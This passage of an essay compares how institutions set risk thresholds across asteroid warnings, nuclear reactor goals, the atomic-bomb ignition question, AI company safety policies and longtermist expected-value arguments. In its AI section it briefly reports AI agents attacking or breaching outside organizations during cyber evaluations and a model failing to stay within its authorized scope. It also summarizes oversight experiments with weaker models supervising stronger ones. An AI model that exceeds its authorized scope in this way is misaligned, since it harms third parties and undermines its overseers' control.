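None of these conditions requires anyone to launch a space mission. In the United States, the National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021) treats launching one as a separate decision, with its own analysis of risks and benefits, and includes an appendix comparing the costs of space missions with those of natural disasters.

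### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The first asteroid to meet the conditions was 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile discovered on 27 December 2024. It was about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city but too small to threaten humanity. Todd Borzych's *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025), a review for NASA, covers the response from discovery onwards.

| Date | Chance of impact in December 2032 | Response |
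|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | Telescopes made routine follow-up observations |
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | IAWN notified SMPAG and the United Nations |
| 5 February | 1.6% | SMPAG judged it too early to recommend missions |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Astronomers continued observing with larger telescopes |
| 20 February | 0.28% | NASA kept monitoring the orbit |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN gave the all-clear |

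The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger (NASA, *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025). The European Space Agency (ESA) calculated a peak of 2.8% from much the same observations.

An asteroid's estimated chance of hitting the Earth usually rises and then drops sharply, as ESA explains in *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if it lies on that line, the chance of impact is about 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.2%. Further observations shorten the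 line again, and once the Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to almost zero.

The rise was therefore evidence of greater danger, even though an impact remained unlikely. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), the notice of 29 January, had warned that the probability could reach "a couple tens of percent" by April but would more likely drop below 1%.

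An all-clear does not show that an asteroid warning was a mistake. If an institution warns when the estimated chance of impact reaches 1%, and the estimates are accurate, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that just cross that threshold will miss. The institution and its audience have to expect this. Astronomers can check whether the estimates are accurate over many asteroids, but not from a single case.

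#### What waiting cost

SMPAG could have begun formal mission planning in January. The probability was above 1%, and the estimated size was 40–90 metres, which straddled the 50-metre limit. SMPAG instead decided to wait until about the end of April, when the asteroid would fade from view, unless the threat grew sooner. Borzych notes that the thresholds are guidance rather than orders, and that NASA expected to lose little time by waiting. The three-month delay was short compared with the almost eight years until the possible impact, and it allowed time to gather much better information.

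For the same reason, nobody formally requested pictures of 2024 YR4 from Lucy, a NASA spacecraft on its way to other asteroids. ESA had asked whether Lucy could take them, and the spacecraft's team thought it might be feasible but would involve significant risks and costs. The pictures could have made the estimate of the asteroid's orbit about ten times more precise, but telescopes on the ground could achieve the same precision within a month.

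Some delays had more serious consequences. Radar can measure an asteroid's orbit very precisely, but only while the asteroid is close. The one available radar, at Goldstone in California, could have observed 2024 YR4 until about 29 December, just as the asteroid was reaching level 1 on the Torino scale, which ranks impact hazards from 0 to 10. By the time the risk attracted wider attention, the asteroid was out of the radar's range. Lance Benner, a radar specialist at NASA, told Borzych that the larger Arecibo radar, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have removed the asteroid from the risk list early on. After missing this chance, NASA tried automated alerts for objects that reach level 1, which happens two or three times a year, so that it would consider inexpensive action at a lower level of risk.

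When the asteroid faded from view in 2025, it also had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, and an impact could have endangered satellites and astronauts. Barbee (2025) found that deflection already looked impractical and that the best reconnaissance missions would launch in late 2028, leaving about three years to develop them. Waiting for the asteroid to become visible again in 2028 would have used up most of that time.

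Astronomers did not have to wait that long. In February 2026 they observed the asteroid with the James Webb Space Telescope and ruled out a lunar impact, as ESA reported in *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. NASA (2026) stresses that the asteroid's path had not changed, only people's knowledge of it. The asteroid was always going to miss Earth and the Moon but, as with Bostrom's lion cave, people had to decide based on what they knew at the time.

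### Goals for nuclear reactors

Asteroid thresholds are used to decide when to respond to a particular object, whereas the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets goals for how much risk a reactor may pose at all. Under its 1986 policy statement, *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants*, an average person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The statement sets a similar limit for cancer.

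Those goals are hard to apply directly, so the NRC uses simpler ones, which it measures per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year):

- Core damage, in which the fuel overheats and begins to fail, should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years.
- A large early release of radioactive material, before people nearby can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.
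- For new designs, the goal for any large release is less than once in a million reactor-years.

The United States has about 94 operating reactors. If each had exactly the permitted risk of core damage, the country would have about one such accident per century.

No company can run a reactor for 10,000 years to check the figure. Engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a chain of smaller failures that happen often enough to count. Consider a made-up plant that loses power from the grid once every 20 years. It has three emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in ten, and operators fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. If the generators fail independently, the annual chance of core damage by this route is:

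0.05 × (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.000005, or one in 200,000

Engineers repeat this calculation for every route they can identify and add up the results. To estimate the chance of a large release, they multiply each result by the chance that the containment building also fails.

The weak point is the assumption that the generators fail independently. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flood or a maintenance error disables all three. The chance that none of them works then rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. The chance of core damage by this route rises to about one in 18,000, more than half the total that the NRC's goal allows. A similar failure happened at Fukushima in 2011, when an earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators.

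The early use of probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear reactors showed the danger of overconfidence. In 1975 the *Reactor Safety Study*, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. A review committee reported in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

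The cores of five large power reactors have melted or been destroyed in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. One was at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The rate is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the American goal of one per 10,000. The comparison is crude, because the reactors had different designs and regulators, and a single tsunami caused three of the five accidents. But it shows why a calculated frequency of one in a million deserves less trust than one in a hundred.

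### The calculation before the first atomic bomb

The physicists who built the atomic bomb had neither a safety goal nor any earlier accidents to learn from. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread around the world.

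The question was whether the burning region would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost it as radiation. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, soon concluded that it would not. The best-known written version of the calculation is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They made assumptions that favoured ignition, such as a very high rate of fusion, and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. Even so, they recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

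"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" gives a margin of safety rather than a probability. The famous probability comes from Arthur Compton, who directed part of the bomb project. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him for a magazine article in 1959 and reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculations gave a slightly lower figure.

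This is weak evidence that anyone used such a threshold. The interview appeared 14 years after the test, and no known calculation from the project produced the number. Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), gives no figure but describes a stricter standard, under which the bombs must never be made unless the physicists reached a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not ignite the air or the sea. In a 1976 article, Bethe rejected the story of a remaining three-in-a-million chance and argued that ignition was impossible. Compton may have used the number to mean "practically zero".

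The story has nevertheless inspired a proposal to estimate a "Compton constant" for AI, the probability that humanity loses control of a highly advanced system. Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), and Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the constant before building such a system. The researchers tested how often a weaker AI model could oversee a stronger one in four games. When the stronger model had a large advantage, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game and 9% to 14% in the other three.

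A duty to calculate would make companies state their assumptions, which others could then criticize. But the result would be much less reliable than the one for the atmosphere. Konopinski and his colleagues could compare two physical quantities and choose assumptions that overstated the danger. Success rates in games depend on the games, and nobody knows how well those rates predict control over a system that doesn't exist yet. A company could not use such evidence to show that the chance was below three in a million, so a strict limit would in practice be a ban.

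### When AI developers cannot rule out a danger

AI developers' safety policies mostly describe dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires, rather than setting a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Testing can more easily show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one, because better prompts or tools might reveal a capability that the tests missed. Some companies therefore apply the safeguards once they can no longer rule the capability out.

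In May 2025, Anthropic released its AI model Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could give significant help to people trying to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could do so.

OpenAI faced a more expensive version of the decision in 2026. Its policy has a "Critical" level for cyber capability, which broadly means that a model could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Safeguards for a Critical model apply during development as well as after release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened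 controls.

OpenAI paused some work because Astra might have reached the Critical level, then released the model with restrictions after confirming that it had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company reached that conclusion on 1 September and began a limited rollout two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI restricts the full capability to a small group.

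OpenAI took costlier steps after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July. In August, it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

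Anthropic's earlier policy promised to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that unconditional promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. But in August, after its models breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

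A threshold that a company sets for itself therefore gives limited assurance, because the company can change the threshold when following it would hurt the business. Anthropic's reason for doing so may be a good one, since a pause removes less of the risk and is harder to justify if a competitor would build an equally dangerous model anyway. But a company that simply wants to keep going could give the same reason, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

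### Is existing practice evidence of what is rational?

In all these fields, institutions take small steps on weak evidence and require stronger evidence for larger ones. Astronomers observed the asteroid 2024 YR4 when its estimated chance of hitting Earth was 0.05% and warned governments at 1%, but space agencies did not recommend a mission even at 3%. The NRC must ensure adequate protection of the public regardless of cost, but it can normally order further improvements to an existing plant only if they would make it substantially safer and the benefit justifies the expense. OpenAI restricted work because of a possible risk and shelved a release after seeing a model misbehave.

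This ordering follows from the break-even formula, since a cheaper measure has a lower break-even probability. Observation also helps people avoid paying for expensive measures they don't need. Specialists in very different fields have arrived at the same ordering, which is some evidence that it is sensible.

The specific thresholds are much less well justified. If they were based on expected losses, they would fall as the possible harm increased. IAWN's 1% threshold applies equally to an object of 11 metres, which might only break windows, and to one of 10 kilometres, which could kill most people on Earth. A 1% chance of the larger impact would mean tens of millions of expected deaths. Astronomers would surely raise the alarm about it at a lower probability, but the formal rule doesn't require them to. SMPAG explains the 1% figure partly on the grounds that people and governments can understand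 it. That is a good reason for a communication rule, but it gives little basis for deciding how much risk is tolerable.

The figure attributed to Compton, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere, is less cautious than it sounds. It is close to the NRC's annual goal for a large radioactive release from a new reactor, but such a release would be a regional disaster, while igniting the atmosphere would have killed everyone. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that chance amounted to some 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

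Law and habit explain some of these differences. The NRC has a legal duty to protect the public from reactors, so it must decide what level of risk is acceptable. No comparable regulator existed for the atomic bomb, and AI companies largely wrote their own thresholds. The lack of a rule in such cases doesn't mean the risk was too small to need one.

Existing practice is also a better guide where institutions can discover their mistakes. Astronomers can check orbit calculations against new observations, and reactor engineers can count failed generators and revise their estimates. An institution that required too much evidence before acting on a risk of human extinction would have no such chance to correct itself.

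## Does the value of future generations make any reduction in risk decisive?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors could rebuild and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. Bostrom quotes this passage and then tries to calculate what extinction would destroy. His totals are so large that even a tiny reduction in risk seems to outweigh any ordinary good.

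### Bostrom's calculation

For his lowest total, Bostrom assumes that a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years, which makes about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives in expectation. On the same assumptions, the $10 billion programme in the earlier example, which lowers the risk by three in a million, would save an expected 30 billion lives at about 33 cents each.

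His highest total assumes that humanity spreads through the universe and that most future minds run on computers. He estimates that this would allow at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He then supposes that this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct, and that someone lowers existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The expected number of lives saved is:

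10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰

Bostrom gives the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, but his own inputs produce a figure ten billion times larger. The slip doesn't affect his argument, since even 10²⁰ lives is more than ten billion times the world's present population.

Bostrom says one might conclude that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. He adds that saving a billion lives would matter mainly through its effect on existential risk, whether good or bad. This reasoning is hard to apply, because if a change in risk of 10⁻²⁰ is decisive for or against an action, nobody can tell whether a given action will raise or lower the risk by that amount.

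### The moral assumptions

The calculation depends on three moral assumptions, which Bostrom states openly and says he could relax.

He assumes that creating a happy person is good in the same way as saving one. Some philosophers think that morality is about making people's lives go better, and that nobody is worse off for never having existed. On that view, extinction is still terrible for the people it kills, but the 10¹⁶ later lives no longer count. Even someone who counts future people has to assume that their lives will be good on the whole, because if those lives contained more suffering than happiness, the same multiplication would count against preventing extinction.

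Bostrom also assumes that value adds up without limit, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. If instead each further trillion lives added half as much value as the trillion before, no future, however large, could be worth more than twice as much as the first trillion lives. Reducing the risk by 10⁻²⁰ would then be worth almost nothing.

Finally, he assumes that a life counts equally whenever it occurs. If value fell by 1% for each year of delay, a population that lasted forever would be worth only about as much as 100 years of its existence today. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives would count as about a billion. But discounting at this rate also has the strange result that one death today would matter more than 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now, just because of the date.

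Someone can reasonably reject any of these assumptions, and many people do. The calculation also relies on expected value at extremely small probabilities, which raises the separate problem of fanaticism. But a critic who accepts both the assumptions and this use of expected value can still object that Bostrom leaves out the chance that humanity will survive this century and go extinct in a later one.

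### Thorstad's challenge

The philosopher David Thorstad develops this objection in *High risk, low reward* (2023), using a model that he takes from Toby Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, v. Each carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens afterwards. Humanity has a chance of 1 − r of surviving this century, (1 − r)² of surviving the next one too, and so on, so the expected value of the future is:

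v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If r is 20%, the future is worth (0.8 ÷ 0.2)v = 4v, or four centuries of human life. If r is 0.1%, it is worth almost 1,000 centuries.

Suppose that a mitigation effort removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. If f is 10%, the risk this century falls from 20% to 18%. If humanity survives the century, it gets v for that century plus a future worth 4v, or 5v in total. The effort raises the chance of getting this 5v from 80% to 82%, so the expected value rises from 4v to 4.1v, a gain of 0.1v.

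The gain is the same at any level of risk. The effort raises the chance of survival by f × r, and survival is worth v ÷ r, so the gain is:

f × r × (v ÷ r) = fv

Let v be the value of one more century. At a risk of 2%, the same effort would raise the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points instead of 2, but survival would be worth 50v instead of 5v. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain only v.

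This greatly reduces Bostrom's figures. With his lowest population of a billion people, a century contains about a billion lives. If the risk is 20% in every century, lowering it by a millionth of a percentage point this century saves about 50 lives in expectation, compared with 100 million in Bostrom's calculation. He assumed the survivors would have ten million more centuries, but at 20% a century their chance of lasting even 100 centuries is about two in ten billion.

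The result is awkward for people who argue that existential risk is both very high and overwhelmingly important to reduce. Ord, for example, puts the risk by 2100 at one in six. If high risk persists, people who survive one catastrophe can expect a short future, so preventing that catastrophe achieves less. If removing a tenth of the risk costs the same whether the risk is high or low, the level of risk makes no difference to the value of doing so. If removing a tenth of a percentage point costs the same at every level, that reduction is worth a hundred times less when the risk is 20% than when it is 0.2%.

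#### Does growth rescue the argument?

Later centuries might be more valuable than this one because more people will be alive or their lives will be better. Thorstad tests several patterns of growth in value. The tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one under linear growth, 100 times as much under quadratic growth, and 1,000 times as much under cubic growth, which could represent settlement of space in all directions.

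| Growth in the value of a century | Gain from removing 10% of this century's risk, if r = 20% | If r = 2% | If r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | About 75 million v |

Growth raises the value of mitigation, but far more when the risk is low. With a 20% risk and cubic growth, mitigation is worth about 60 centuries of value, which is considerable but far below Bostrom's totals.

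Mitigation could also have lasting effects, for instance by founding institutions that make every later century safer. If the risk started at 20% per century, removing 10% of that risk in every century would gain only about 0.56v, while removing 90% would gain 45v. Thorstad accepts that removing all risk forever would have infinite value in the model, but knows of no proposal that could do this.

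### The time of perils

The assumption that the risk stays constant most needs defending. Many people who think the risk is high also think it will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilization has the technology to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control it. A civilization that survives this period becomes much safer.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later century. Surviving this century is then worth about 1,000v instead of 5v. Removing 10% of this century's risk still raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, but the gain is 0.02 × 1,000v = 20v, which is 200 times larger than before.

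The gain depends heavily on how long the danger lasts and how far the risk then falls. The first row of this table applies Thorstad's formula to a danger that ends with this century, and the other rows are his results.

| Length of the dangerous period, at 20% a century | Gain if later risk is 1% a century | If 0.1% | If 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
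| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for a two-century danger followed by a risk of 0.1%, but his formula and his own table give 16.)

He compares this with a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, the person has a 64% chance of surviving to live a long and happy life, and it makes sense to spend a lot on improving those odds. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the days they have.

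The effect of a higher risk therefore depends on how long the danger lasts. If it ends with this century, doubling today's risk doubles the value of removing a tenth of it, because survivors would still have a safe future. A higher permanent risk also shortens the expected future, which cancels out that increase in value. This is also why Growiec and Prettner's "paradox of doom" and Jones's spending model give different results for the effect of a higher risk.

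### Will the risk fall?

The main reason to think risk is high now is that new technologies have given people new means of destruction. Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain why. The 20v result requires a 200-fold fall, from 20% to 0.1%.

One proposed explanation is that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who will acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why this would happen soon, or how it would lower the risk so much. He argues that if a country with 5% of the world's people came, through greater unity, to care equally about everyone, it would have at most 20 times as many people to protect, and so at most 20 times as much reason to reduce existential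 risk. As for patience, voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

The figure of 20 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures how much a country's motive would grow, and the risk could fall by more or less than that. For example, a world with one government might remove the danger of nuclear war almost entirely. Thorstad also accepts that several virtues together might be enough. His criticism that nobody has shown this in detail seems correct.

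Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 growth model gives an economic explanation. As people become richer, each extra dollar of consumption matters less to them, while they have more to lose by dying. They should therefore move workers and research from producing goods to improving safety. In the model, existential risk rises with consumption and falls with safety spending. Under a range of assumptions, the risk rises to a peak and then falls towards zero.

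Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but has several objections:

- Consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas most people who think the risk is high worry about technologies such as AI and synthetic biology. Technology also improves safety in the model, so results about consumption may not apply to it.
- Safety research can create danger. The ability to deflect an asteroid away from the Earth is also the ability to deflect one towards it, and Ord has argued against developing it for that reason.
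- The model assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way. In reality, each country would prefer others to pay, and governments have little incentive to protect people far in the future.

The last objection is the hardest to answer, because people who want more spending on existential risk usually say that governments are badly neglecting it. They can't also rely on a model in which governments spend the right amount, unless they expect the neglect to end.

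Others expect settling other planets to make humanity safe, since one disaster would then be unlikely to kill everyone. This would help greatly against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six from all causes. Thorstad doubts that a Mars colony would protect humanity from a hostile superintelligence, and he thinks people who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably send it to Mars too. Settlements light years apart might be safe from each other's disasters, but he thinks they won't exist for many millennia.

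Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, for instance by giving one entity control over all the other risks. This is a large omission, because Ord attributes more than half of this century's existential risk to AI. If the main danger is a single transition to very capable AI, that danger could pass within decades, and a civilization that survived it might be much better able to prevent pandemics and war. But a system powerful enough to suppress every other danger would itself be dangerous, and nobody knows whether the transition would lead to lasting safety.

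### How much credence does the long-term case need?

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) concludes that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. Even if this conclusion is correct, it may not defeat the long-term argument. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a 20% risk per century is permanent, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after this century. Removing 10% of this century's risk is worth 0.1v in the first case and 200v in the second. The expected value is about 2.1v, more than 20 times what the constant-risk model gives, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the risk falls.

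Uncertainty also matters if the risk is constant but nobody knows its level. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives the example of the economist Nicholas Stern, who used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year in his work on climate change. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks this is at least ten times too high. At Stern's rate, humanity would last 1,000 years on average, and at a tenth of it, 10,000 years. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect 5,500 years, the same as under a constant risk of about 0.018% a year. This is much closer to the lower rate than to Stern's because the low-risk future is so much longer.

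The same post quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly certain either that humanity will survive for a billion years or that it won't. If so, the case for longtermism need not rely on tiny probabilities of a long future. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a single estimate of r as known, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to use Bostrom's totals. Ten million centuries of survival require a later risk of around one in ten million per century, and few of the arguments for a time of perils are meant to show that the risk will fall that far.

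### Tarsney's epistemic challenge

All these calculations assume that preventing extinction now makes a difference for as long as humanity survives. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney (2023) asks whether people's ability to predictably influence the future fades faster than the future's potential value grows.

There are good reasons to expect our ability to predict the effects of our actions to fade over time. Experts predict politics and economics poorly, and their accuracy declines as they look further ahead. Small differences in complex systems can have large effects later. It is also hard to find anyone who predicted the effects of their actions even a few centuries ahead.

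Preventing extinction is a relatively favourable case, because both survival and extinction tend to last. A reform might be repealed in 50 years, or might have happened anyway, but humanity would not come back after going extinct. Even so, later events could end the benefit of having survived. A second catastrophe could wipe humanity out. Or, if humanity had died out the first time, another intelligent species might eventually have evolved or arrived and filled the same part of the universe. Tarsney combines the chances of such events into a single annual probability, also called r, which acts like a discount rate on the benefit.

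He then compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is a public health programme providing vitamin A, which saves a life for about $3,000, so the money buys roughly 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is reducing existential risk, and Tarsney deliberately chooses a low estimate of how much the money would reduce it. The money would pay for about two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in the next thousand years, and he assumes it would raise the chance of surviving those years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. This is equivalent to assuming that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could lower the risk by only one percentage point.

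In one of Tarsney's models, people eventually settle other stars, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, and the value of civilization grows with the volume of space they occupy. He finds that reducing existential risk then does more good than vitamin A if r is below about 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% a century. Once r is low enough for space settlement to provide most of the value, dividing r by ten multiplies the benefit by about 10,000.

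That threshold is lower than most estimates of the risk today. Ord's estimate of one in six per century is equivalent to about 0.18% a year, more than ten times the threshold. But r describes events more than a thousand years from now, so the comparison again depends on whether the risk will fall.

In Tarsney's other model, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing, so the benefit is much smaller. Suppose ten billion people live there in good health. Each year of their existence is then worth a million times what the vitamin A programme achieves. The expected benefit is this value multiplied by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and divided by r, which exceeds the benefit of the vitamin A programme only if r is below one in 50 million a year.

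These thresholds depend on how much $1 million can reduce extinction risk, and estimates vary enormously. Tarsney cites one by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, which implies a reduction of at least 10⁻⁷, five million times Tarsney's figure. With Todd's estimate, reducing the risk would be the better choice for any r below 10% a year, even if humanity never left Earth. Tarsney warns against taking any of these numbers too seriously. Still, the comparison shows that doubts about the distant future can matter less than doubts about whether the money reduces the risk.

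When Tarsney allows for uncertainty about r and the other inputs, the case for reducing existential risk becomes much stronger if the aim is to maximize expected value. But much of that expected value may come from unlikely futures in which r is very low, people travel quickly between stars and their machines capture most of the stars' energy. An anonymous reviewer suggested that such futures might have a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considers overconfident. He concludes that the case for longtermism depends on either plausible but debatable assumptions about the future or a willingness to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

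### What remains if the long-term argument fails

The case from present lives doesn't depend on the value of future generations. Shulman and Thornley counted only Americans who are already alive and found that the benefits to them exceeded the cost of preventing catastrophes. How safe the 30th century is makes no difference to those people. Thorstad accepts that some mitigation may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today, and says that his argument does little to challenge this case.

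Higher risk also strengthens the case for acting for the sake of people alive now. If an effort removes a given fraction of the risk, doubling the risk doubles the expected number of present people saved. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction this century therefore has a stronger reason to act for their sake than someone who puts it at 2%, even if the danger will never end.

The value of present lives alone doesn't make every reduction in risk decisive. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save, in expectation, about 80 of the 8 billion people now alive. A government that values each life at $10 million should pay up to $800 million for that reduction. A donor who could instead save lives with vitamin A for $3,000 each should pay no more than $240,000.

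## Is this Pascal's mugging, and may very small probabilities be ignored?

In a Pascal's mugging, a stranger who demands money is almost certainly lying, but the stakes he names are so large that anyone who maximizes expected value seems obliged to pay. Critics of work on existential risk sometimes say that it relies on the same reasoning, since Bostrom's largest estimates of expected value also come from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous value.

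The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagined a mugger who demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes, and a fourth arrow makes the number larger still.

The obvious reply to the mugger is that a bigger claim deserves a smaller probability, but Yudkowsky worried in *Pascal's Mugging* that the probability might not shrink fast enough. The usual formal versions of Occam's razor assign a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is. Adding an arrow in Knuth's up-arrow notation makes the mugger's claim only one symbol longer, but it makes the number of victims incomprehensibly larger.

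*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a dialogue between the mugger and Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who had argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies a religious life. The mugger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for his wallet. If the chance that the mugger will keep his word is one in a quadrillion, handing over the wallet gains Pascal 1,000 happy days in expectation. The mugger says his powers are finite, so Pascal can't escape the argument by refusing to reason about infinity, and he hands over the wallet.

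### A mugger who cites existential risk

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a sequel by the philosopher Dylan Balfour, the mugger's story involves no magic. He tells a descendant of Pascal in a pub that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The brewery that makes the descendant's beer, he says, also develops vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish one in time, so buying the mugger a pint would save humanity.

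Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion, and the rest of the story one in a million if the plague is real, so the whole story has a probability of one in a quadrillion. But he also accepts Bostrom's lowest estimate of the number of future lives, 10 quadrillion, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway. The mugger divides his estimate by 100 and still gets a tenth of a life. (He calls this 200 days, but a tenth of his 20,000-day life is 2,000.) Pascal gives in too early. Under Thorstad's constant risk of 20% a century, the expected future is about four centuries, or 4 billion lives at Bostrom's lowest population. The pint would then save four millionths of a life, which the vitamin A programme could do for about a cent. The mugger would have to defend his claims about the Earth's future against this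 reply, though a mugger free to name any number could get around it.

The mugger then warns Pascal that he will face the same problem with every choice. If he drives to a shop near a diplomatic building, he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that the shop's calming blue packaging might make some future leader less impulsive, and suggests that these effects cancel out. The mugger replies that they are unlikely to cancel exactly, and that even the smallest difference matters more than anything Pascal knows about the groceries.

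This is a difficulty for expected value, because the choice of shop would depend on which of two invented stories is slightly more plausible. It is less of a problem for a vaccine programme, because the evidence that the programme would help is much better than the evidence that it would cause a catastrophe.

### Do real cases fit the story?

People often act on small chances without anyone calling it Pascal's mugging, as when pilots train for engine failure or citizens vote. Suppose one vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and electing the better candidate would make each of 340 million people $100 better off. The total benefit would be $34 billion, so the vote is worth $3,400 to the country in expectation.

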